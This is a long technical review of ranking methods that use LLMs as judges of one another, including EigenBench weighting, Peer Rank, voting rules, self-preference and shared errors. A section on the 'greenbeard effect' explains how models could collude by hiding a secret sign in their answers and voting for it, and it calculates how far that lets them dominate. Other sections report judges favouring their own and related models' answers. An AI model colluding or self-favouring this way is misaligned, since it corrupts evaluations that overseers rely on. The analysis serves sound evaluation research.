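In the eight-model kindness run, Gemini 2.5 Pro's vote counted about twice as much as Llama 4 Maverick's. Compared with equal votes, the weighting moved about 10% of the total vote from the five lowest models to the three highest. The effect on the ratings depends on how differently those two groups judged. If their average rows were 0.366 apart, like those of two typical people in the human check, the scores would change by 0.035 in total, or about six Elo points for a typical model. That could reorder Kimi K2, GPT 4.1 and Grok 4, which are within nine points of each other, but not close the 116-point gap between Gemini and Llama.

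This is only an estimate, because Chang and colleagues report no run with equal weights. Such a run would need only one pass through the trust matrix they had already fitted, and no new verdicts.

The result on the GPQA science questions is also little evidence of whether the weighting helps. Each of the 15 judges had between 4.8% and 7.6% of the vote, compared with an equal share of 6.7%, and the weighting moved less than 5% of the total vote. A plain average would probably have ordered the models about as well.

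The weighting can have a large effect when the judges form camps. In the earlier example, two camps give each other only 1% and 2% of their endorsement. A plain average gives the favoured camp 50.5% of the score if the camps are equal in size, while the eigenvector gives it 66.7%. The weighting therefore matters most when the judges disagree most, which is also when it is hardest to tell which of them are right.

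### Peer Rank

An older method, Peer Rank, does come with a comparison against equal votes. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) introduced the method, in which chatbots compare one another's answers in pairs. Every judge starts with an equal vote. The method calculates each model's average win rate and rescales the rates so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It divides these by their total to get the votes for the next round, and repeats until the votes settle. Li and colleagues assumed, as Chang and colleagues did later, that better contestants are better reviewers.

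The test of this weighting used 80 open-ended questions and five models of the time. The table gives win rates in percent, with those from human judges in the last column.

| Model | Equal votes | Weighted votes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Claude | 66.2 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Vicuna | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 |

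With weighting, the win rates differed from the human ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, down from 4.0. Weighting did not change the order of the models, which already matched the human order with equal votes. In a second run, with only Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and a model called Zephyr, equal votes wrongly put Zephyr 11 Elo points ahead of Vicuna, and weighted votes put Vicuna 4 points ahead. In the contest between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, weighting raised agreement with people from 43.75% to 46.25%, a difference of two questions out of 80.

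Li and colleagues took the match with the human ranking as support for their assumption. But equal votes produced the same ranking in the main run, and the weights did not closely follow judging skill. GPT-4's votes carried 48.8% of the total weight and Claude's carried 37.7%. Of the three models tested individually as judges, Claude agreed with people least often, on 60.7% of comparisons. GPT-3.5 agreed on 62.1%, yet its win rate implies a weight of only about 5%.

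Some of the improvement may have come from giving more weight to decisive judges. Judges who choose almost at random pull every win rate towards 50%, so weighting all judges equally can understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Any scheme that favours decisive judges would widen the measured gap, whether or not those judges write good answers.

### Are good answerers good judges?

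On questions with right answers, models that answer more accurately are often better judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how accurately models solved problems with how accurately they judged other models' solutions. The correlation was 0.80 on mathematics problems, 0.71 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects and 0.90 on programming tasks.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) was less encouraging, finding that the two abilities were generally only weakly correlated when judges used ordinary step-by-step prompts. The correlation rose by an average of 0.35 when each judge used its own answer as a reference. This makes sense, because a judge that compares other answers with its own can judge well only if its own answer is good. Without that reference, a model can know how to solve a problem and still fail to use that knowledge when it judges.

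The link does not always hold for open-ended work. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that had four small models answer the same questions and score one another's answers, then returned the answer with the highest score. The paper also tested each model as the only scorer. The table shows the percentage of answers on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, that GPT-4o-mini rated better than a reference answer.

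| Model | Its own answers | The answers it chose as sole judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.2 | 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 29.6 |

Llama wrote the worst answers but was the best judge. If each model's vote had been weighted by the quality of its own answers, Llama's would have counted least.

Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and none of these tests concerns kindness. One could test the premise more directly by checking whether a model trained to be loving is better than the original model at telling which answers came from other loving models. If it is no better, giving its votes extra weight is hard to justify.

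### Giving every judge the same vote

Even when every judge's vote counts equally, the votes can be combined in different ways. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank all six answers to each question, then compared several voting rules. They preferred Kemeny-Young, which picks the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings.

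Suppose three judges rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B has the best average place, 1.6 against A's 1.8, even though three of the five judges prefer A to B. Kemeny-Young uses the ranking that conflicts least with the judges' pairwise preferences. Here that is A, B, C, which has four conflicts because two judges prefer both B and C to A. Every other order has at least five. Placing C between B and A makes those two judges' preference for B over A count for more when places are averaged, but not under Kemeny-Young.

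Gao and colleagues compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous models' answers. On general questions that GPT-4 wrote, the median correlation was 0.57 for Kemeny-Young, 0.50 for plain averaging and 0.37 for the best single judge. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates a candidate, used the same rankings but had a median of −0.14, so the voting rule can matter a great deal even when every judge counts equally.

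Kemeny-Young's advantage over averaging is less certain. On a quarter of the questions, the Kemeny-Young ranking's correlation with the human ranking was below −0.2. Some variation between questions is expected, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by overall performance, and a generally weaker model will sometimes give the best answer. A different rule did slightly better than Kemeny-Young on average when measured by Kendall's tau.

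A rating system can also use an eigenvector while counting every judge's vote equally. In *Rank Centrality* (2012), a random walker at one candidate picks another at random and moves there with a probability equal to the new candidate's share of wins in comparisons between the two. Otherwise the walker stays put. The walker spends more time on candidates who win often, especially against strong opponents.

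Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have Bradley-Terry strengths of 2, 1 and 1. A walker at A picks B half the time and then moves with probability 1/3, so it goes from A to B with probability 1/6. It goes from B to A with probability 1/3. The walker therefore spends twice as long at A as at B, and its long-run shares of time at A, B and C are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, in proportion to their strengths. Win rates from real data are noisy, but *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) concludes that this method and a version of the usual Bradley-Terry fit are both optimal for identifying the strongest competitors.

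Rank Centrality gives every verdict the same weight, whoever the judge is, and its candidates need not judge anything. So an eigenvector-based rating system does not have to assume that good candidates are good judges. EigenBench needs that assumption because it uses the eigenvector to weight the judges.

### Inferring reliability from the verdicts

Two methods from 2026 weight the judges by their verdicts, so a judge's own answers play no part. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each candidate a score s and each judge k a positive number γ_k, called its discrimination. The probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is

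1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (s_i − s_j)))

A computer fits the scores and the discriminations together, using only the verdicts. In a pool of eight judges, a version of Kimi K2 had a discrimination of 3.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 had 0.05. This means that when two candidates are one unit apart in score, Kimi picks the higher-scoring one 97% of the time and DeepSeek picks it 51% of the time.

The discriminations also act as voting weights. In the best fit, the following sum over the judges is zero for every candidate:

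sum of γ_k × (the candidate's actual wins under judge k − its predicted wins)

An unexpected verdict from Kimi therefore pulls on the scores about 76 times as hard as one from DeepSeek.

EigenBench's fitting step is similar, and it is the same model if each judge's lens is a single number and there are no ties. The lens then serves as the judge's discrimination parameter. Indecisive judges have flatter rows in the trust matrix, so decisive judges have more influence on the ratings even before the eigenvector weights judges by their scores.

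Xu and colleagues tested their method on 20 older models from Chatbot Arena, with ten language models as judges. Both weighted and unweighted rankings were close to the human one. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with the discriminations as weights, which corresponds to three swaps between neighbours, and 0.9699 with equal weights. Xu and colleagues stress that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude was only 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

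In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. That comparison favours the weighted method because its own ranking on the full data was the reference. The paper's simulations give clearer evidence for modelling the judges' differences. When judges varied in discrimination, the equal-weights model's scores stayed biased as data accumulated, even though its error bars shrank.

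Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use nearly the same model, called BT-sigma, which divides the difference in scores by a number for each judge instead of multiplying. They fit it to the probabilities that the judges assign to each answer, which carry more information than a choice alone but which only some models make available. In their main test, eight small models compared summaries of news articles that people had already rated. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 with equal weights and 0.505 with BT-sigma. Most of the gain came from judgements of coherence, where the correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.574.

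The best of the eight judges, Gemma 2 9B, reached 50.4 on its own. Adding the other seven with equal votes made the result slightly worse, and BT-sigma recovered the loss. BT-sigma is still useful because identifying the best judge normally requires human ratings.

The estimated reliabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with how seldom each judge's preferences formed a cycle, and 0.72 with the judges' agreement with people. Qian and colleagues also tried estimating a separate reliability for each quality, such as fluency or relevance, but this barely improved the results. In their data, at least, a good judge of one quality was mostly a good judge of the others, so there would have been little reason to reweight the judges for each quality, as EigenBench does for each constitution.

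Chen and colleagues' system of four small models also has a weighted version, which estimates how often each judge confuses one mark with another. Weighting raised the average result across four tests from 67.4% to 67.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the result rose from 69.5% to 71.0%. On AlpacaEval, the open-ended test, the result fell from 30.4% to 30.2%.

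### When judges disagree about values

Weighting by reliability assumes that the judges are all trying to measure the same thing. That assumption suits mathematics, where a judge who often disagrees with the consensus is probably making mistakes. A judge who often disagrees about kindness may have a different but reasonable idea of what it is.

In the earlier example, candidate A is warm, candidate B is frank and candidate C is neither. Suppose two judges care only about warmth and a third only about frankness, and all three apply their standards consistently. Xu and colleagues' model fits all three judges to a single scale, and the best fit follows the two who agree. The third judge prefers B to A, against that scale, so its discrimination falls to almost zero. B then scores no higher than C, as if the third judge had chosen at random.

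EigenBench can keep the third judge's opinion because its lenses can have more than one number. If A and C value warmth and B values frankness, the eigenvector scores without ties are 0.417 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.250 for C, so B keeps a third of the vote. But if B had scored badly, its view of frankness would have counted for less, even though a low score for warmth isn't evidence that it judges badly.

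In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement between judges is of this kind. They showed 21 language models about 50,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better overall, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 with a consistent opinion on insight all found the first more insightful.

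The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable, with correlations of at least 0.91 between estimates from separate halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These stable differences are unlikely to be just noise, but a method that scores judges by their agreement with a common ranking would partly treat them as error.

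The 85.9% overstates how much judges agree about the attributes of answers. It excludes two judges with a severe order bias, and it covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same definite verdict in both orders, which leaves out many close calls. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Many disagreements about which answer is better are therefore partly disagreements about facts, and in those cases it makes sense to give reliable judges more weight.

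One can also handle the two kinds of disagreement separately. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and used reference labels to learn how much each attribute should count. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. EigenBench already collects a separate verdict on each criterion but weights the criteria equally. Whoever writes a constitution could set those weights openly, so the choice between warmth and frankness would depend less on which models happened to score well.

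## Self-votes, shared errors and collusion among model judges

A judge has a conflict of interest when one of the answers is its own, however the rating system weights its judges. Eigenfactor avoids this by deleting every journal's citations of itself. EigenBench keeps the corresponding diagonal entries of its trust matrix, so every model helps set its own score.

Rearranging t = tT shows how much a self-vote is worth:

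t_j = (endorsement that j receives from the other judges) / (1 − T_jj)

In the three-model example, B and C together contribute 0.204 to A's score. A gives half of its endorsement to itself, which doubles its score to 0.407.

### Removing the self-votes

We follow Eigenfactor by setting the diagonal to zero and rescaling each row to sum to 1. For example, A's row changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.6, 0.4). The table compares the resulting scores with the original scores and with those from a milder correction.

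| Treatment of self-votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.407 | 0.333 | 0.259 |
| Deleted | 0.348 | 0.342 | 0.310 |
| Replaced by the other judges' average | 0.373 | 0.340 | 0.288 |

Deleting self-votes nearly eliminates A's lead over B, but not all of that lead came from self-preference. Suppose all three judges had the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so that none favoured itself. The scores should then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but deleting the diagonal gives 0.403, 0.339 and 0.258. The best model loses most because it can no longer vote for the best answers, which are its own. After deletion, no model can score above one half, because the role of judge cannot stay with the same model for two turns in a row. This hardly matters for thousands of journals, where even *Nature* has only 2% of the total, but it matters in a small group of models.

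The method in the last row of the table avoids this problem. It sets A's share of its own endorsement to 0.35, the average of what B and C give A, and divides the rest between B and C in the same ratio as before. It changes nothing if all the judges agree.

One can also keep the self-votes and rely on the other judges to outweigh them. Gao and colleagues had six models rank all the answers, including their own. The rankings the models gave themselves matched human opinion poorly, but the combined Kemeny-Young ranking stayed close to it. *Agents-as-Peers* leaves self-ratings out, and its data support that choice. On TruthfulQA, the scores models gave themselves correlated with accuracy at 0.54, compared with 0.90 for the scores from their peers.

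### How strongly judges favour their own answers

A model that writes the best answers should prefer them, so a high win rate for its own answers does not prove bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The table gives the average place of each model's answers, where 1 is best. (The places follow from the published win rates and differences.)

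| Model | Place from the other seven judges | Place from itself | Difference | Wins it gave itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
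| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Win rates alone would not have revealed this bias in the two Qwen models, which usually ranked their own answers below their rivals'. Win rates would also have made Opus seem the most biased, although the other judges mostly ranked it first too. The difference in places can understate bias in a highly ranked model. The other judges ranked Opus second on average, so its difference could hardly have exceeded 1.0.

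In a plain average of eight judges, a self-vote shifts a model's result by only an eighth of the vote's bias. That still puts Sol fourth, ahead of Sonnet, although the other judges would reverse their order. Ansari and colleagues had not finished a blinded review by physicians, so the study cannot show whose rankings were closer to clinical quality.

### Bias, noise or taste

Poor judgement can look like self-preference. Many studies count a judge's vote for its own answer as bias whenever that answer was worse than a rival's. But a judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and will then often pick its own by chance. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much less the judge favoured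 the replacement.

Comparing a judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for other models' inferior answers helps distinguish self-preference from uncertainty. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 33.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 41.1% to other models' wrong answers, so it showed no sign of favouring itself. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B gave 43.5% to its own inferior answers and only 20.6% to other models', so it did favour itself. Across 16 mostly older models, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

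Noise explains much less of what Ansari and colleagues found. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in place 4.5 on average. This would raise the two Qwen models' own answers, which the other judges put near the bottom, but lower those of Opus, Terra and Flash. It could account for at most 0.2 of Sol's 2.94 places.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding and instruction-following tests on which a program can check every requirement. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not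 remove it.

The remaining possibility is that a model ranks its own answers highly because they match its taste. A model that favors thorough answers will write them and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. For a disputed trait such as kindness, this preference may be a legitimate opinion, and deleting the self-vote would discard part of it. The self-vote should not count if the model only prefers familiar phrasing.

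### Does hiding the names help?

EigenBench hides the author of each answer from its judges. Ansari and colleagues did the same, and their judges still favoured their own answers. When the researchers revealed the authors' names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so knowing the author can't be the main cause of the bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also removed differences in writing style. Ten models each made thirty selections of 20 sentences from 200 ready-made ones describing characters, events and other story ingredients. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. The selections still reflected the models' preferences, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

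The models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection similar marks and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. A model's preferences in choosing story ingredients therefore did not carry over into its judging, although most models had seemed to prefer their own selections before these corrections. The result suggests that self-preference in ordinary text comes largely from features of the writing. Length is one feature that judges reward in general. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher, other things being equal.

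Labels had a clear effect, however. Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Names had only a small effect in the medical study, perhaps because the models did not recognise their own product names, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Hiding authorship is still worthwhile, although it removes only the part of the bias that depends on knowing the author.

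### Judges also favour their relatives

Deleting the diagonal leaves the votes that models cast for close relatives. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. If each judge had favoured only its own answers, averaging in the verdicts of its sibling, the company's other model, would have roughly halved the effect. Combined with the 1.22 places for own answers, the figure implies that models ranked their sibling's answers about 1.2 places higher than judges from other companies did, and their own about 1.4 places higher. With only two models per company, the study cannot show what the siblings share that causes this.

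Model judges can also favor similar models made by other companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer, beyond the agreement their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama).

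EigenBench's main run is fairly safe from models favoring others from the same developer, because its eight models came from eight developers. Its largest run, with 37 models, is more exposed because some developers made several of them. OpenAI made six and Anthropic four, while Microsoft and Baidu made one each.

### Many judges, few independent witnesses

When language models share mistakes, their agreement is little better evidence than one model's answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different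 companies.

The overlap can be even greater on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

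Peer ranking can still work when models share errors. As in the calculation for the GPQA questions, a judge that is right often enough agrees more often with more accurate candidates. If two models that are both wrong choose the same option with probability r, the judge must be right more than r/(1 + r) of the time, which is 37.5% when r is 0.6 and 47% when r is 0.87. Most judges are right more often than this on an average question, but adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help on questions that most of them get wrong.

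Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their average is as noisy as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

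The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But judgments of kindness would also allow more than one defensible reading, and nine judges who share a reading still add little to what one would provide.

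Methods that infer each judge's reliability from the votes, or weight judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. Xu and colleagues warn that their judge weights do not measure whether a judge is correct. If most judges share a mistake, those that make it most consistently will get the highest weights.

Choosing judges from different families sounds like the natural remedy, but it may help only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

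pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If they erred independently, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With ρ at 0.36, the average within families in one of their tests, the rate is 9.8%, and with ρ at 0.26, the average across families, it is 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while leaving ρ at 0.36 would cut the rate more, to 6.8%.

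The measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, so combining models from different families no longer showed a benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share a mistake. A similar check for EigenBench might be to ask judges which answer is kinder and, in a separate call, which is crueller. This would catch judges who contradict themselves, but not judges who consistently mistake flattery for kindness. EigenBench's error bars don't reflect such consistent mistakes either, because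 they come from resampling the same judges' verdicts.

### Collusion by a shared sign

Self-preference and shared errors can arise without intent, but a developer could also train its models to cheat. Even with names hidden, the models could put a recognisable sign in their answers and vote for any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues tested this threat, which they call the greenbeard effect. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where it refers to a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it.

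Chang and colleagues started with three ordinary personas of GPT 4.1 Mini and added as many as five identical copies of another persona, which was told to use a secret sign and favour it. The copies' ratings rose quickly as more were added, but the ordinary personas' ratings relative to one another barely changed, even when the copies were in the majority. The copies did not always favour their own kind as instructed, and the researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would let the copies dominate once they became a majority.

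A simple model explains both results. Suppose that three honest judges like all answers equally, that G colluders give an answer with the sign m times the strength of any other, and that there are no ties. Solving t = tT, each colluder's score is

(Gm + 3) / (G + 3)

times an honest model's. If m is 4, a colluder picks the marked answer in four comparisons out of five. One colluder then scores 1.75 times as much as an honest model, and each of five colluders scores 2.9 times as much. The honest models keep the same scores relative to one another because the colluders treat them all alike. A group that also marked down one particular rival could change that.

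In this model, how closely the colluders follow the instruction to collude matters more than whether they reach a majority, which is not a special threshold. With m at 100, two colluders among three honest models would take 96% of the score because they form a near-perfect rank sink. Chang and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about models that only partly follow a prompt to collude, but not about models trained to cheat.

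Rewriting all the answers in one plain style before judging could remove a secret sign between colluding models, but it would also remove much of the tone a judge needs to assess kindness. Another defence is to look for groups of judges who rate each other far more highly than other judges rate them. But an honest minority with unusual values would produce the same pattern, and as Aaronson's example of the 98% and the 2% shows, we cannot tell from endorsements alone which side is in the wrong.

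Using judges that are not candidates removes the reward for self-votes, and Xu and colleagues' method allows this. But the outside judges may still be related to some candidates or collude with them through a shared signal.

### People as an outside anchor

EigenTrust resists collusion by relying on pre-trusted peers, and Chang and colleagues' optional teleportation gives people a similar role. Let T be the models' trust matrix, let K people judge the same answers, and let H_k be a matrix in which every row is person k's division of one unit of endorsement. The new trust matrix is

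(1 − p_1 − … − p_K) T + p_1 H_1 + … + p_K H_K

where p_k is the share of every judge's endorsement that person k controls.

Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people on the kindness constitution, varying the two people's shares in many combinations. Giving one person the whole share reproduces that person's ratings. With no human share, the models' scores generally lay between the two people's ratings. This is only a mildly good sign, because many scores would lie between the ratings of two people who disagree as widely as those in the earlier human check.

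Moderate human shares also give limited protection against collusion. Suppose three colluders endorse only each other, while three honest models and the human judges divide their endorsement evenly among all six models. The colluders get the whole score without human judges, 83% of it with a human share of 0.2, and 67% with a share of 0.5. Similarly, if every model has the same mistaken row, a human share of 0.2 removes only a fifth of the shared error.

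Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use human verdicts to correct the model judge instead of diluting it. Suppose a judge picks A over B on 70% of a large set of questions without human ratings. On a smaller set with human ratings, the judge picks A 68% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge overstates A's win rate on the smaller set by 8 percentage points, and subtracting these from 70% gives a corrected win rate of 62%.

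The PP-Rank method multiplies the judge's contribution by a number that it estimates from the data. If the judge predicts people's choices poorly, this number shrinks towards zero and the result depends on human ratings alone. PP-Rank also accounts for evaluation websites showing some pairs of models more often than others. In simulations, it cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision.

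This method still works when every model judge makes the same mistake, as long as the mistake shows up on the questions that people have rated. But Sargent and colleagues proved that when the judge is imperfect, an evaluator must keep collecting human verdicts on randomly chosen pairs. PP-Rank is also designed to measure human preferences, so it cannot correct a prejudice that its human judges share.

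### Who chooses the models and the people?

The choice of models can decide the ranking even if every judge is honest. In the earlier example, A and C value warmth and B values frankness, and the scores are 0.417 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.250 for C. If B's developer enters a second copy of B, both copies tie with A at 0.273. With a third copy, each copy of B scores 0.222 and A falls to 0.194. The ranking changes because three of the five judges now value frankness, instead of one of three, although no judge has changed its opinion.

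Small additions to real populations of models have had small effects. When Chang and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's rating rose from 1530 to 1543. The 13-point rise is consistent with a slight preference for related models, but it could also be noise. The risk is greater on a leaderboard that lets developers enter as many models as they like. EigenBench treats every combination of a model and a persona as a separate member, so adding a member requires only a new prompt, much as joining a file-sharing network again required only a new username.

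Giving each developer one vote to divide among its models could limit this, since a company would no longer gain votes by releasing more versions. But someone would have to decide whether a model that one company fine-tuned from another's should get a separate vote, and models from different companies would still share errors.

Choosing the people raises similar questions. For a medical test, physicians are a sensible choice because they know the relevant facts better than most people. Conservatives may recognise conservatism more accurately, while their opponents may notice different things about it. For kindness, a few volunteers from one university would poorly represent everyone who uses the models. Chang and colleagues' plots at least show the effect of this choice, since they trace each model's score as the weight moves from one person to the other.
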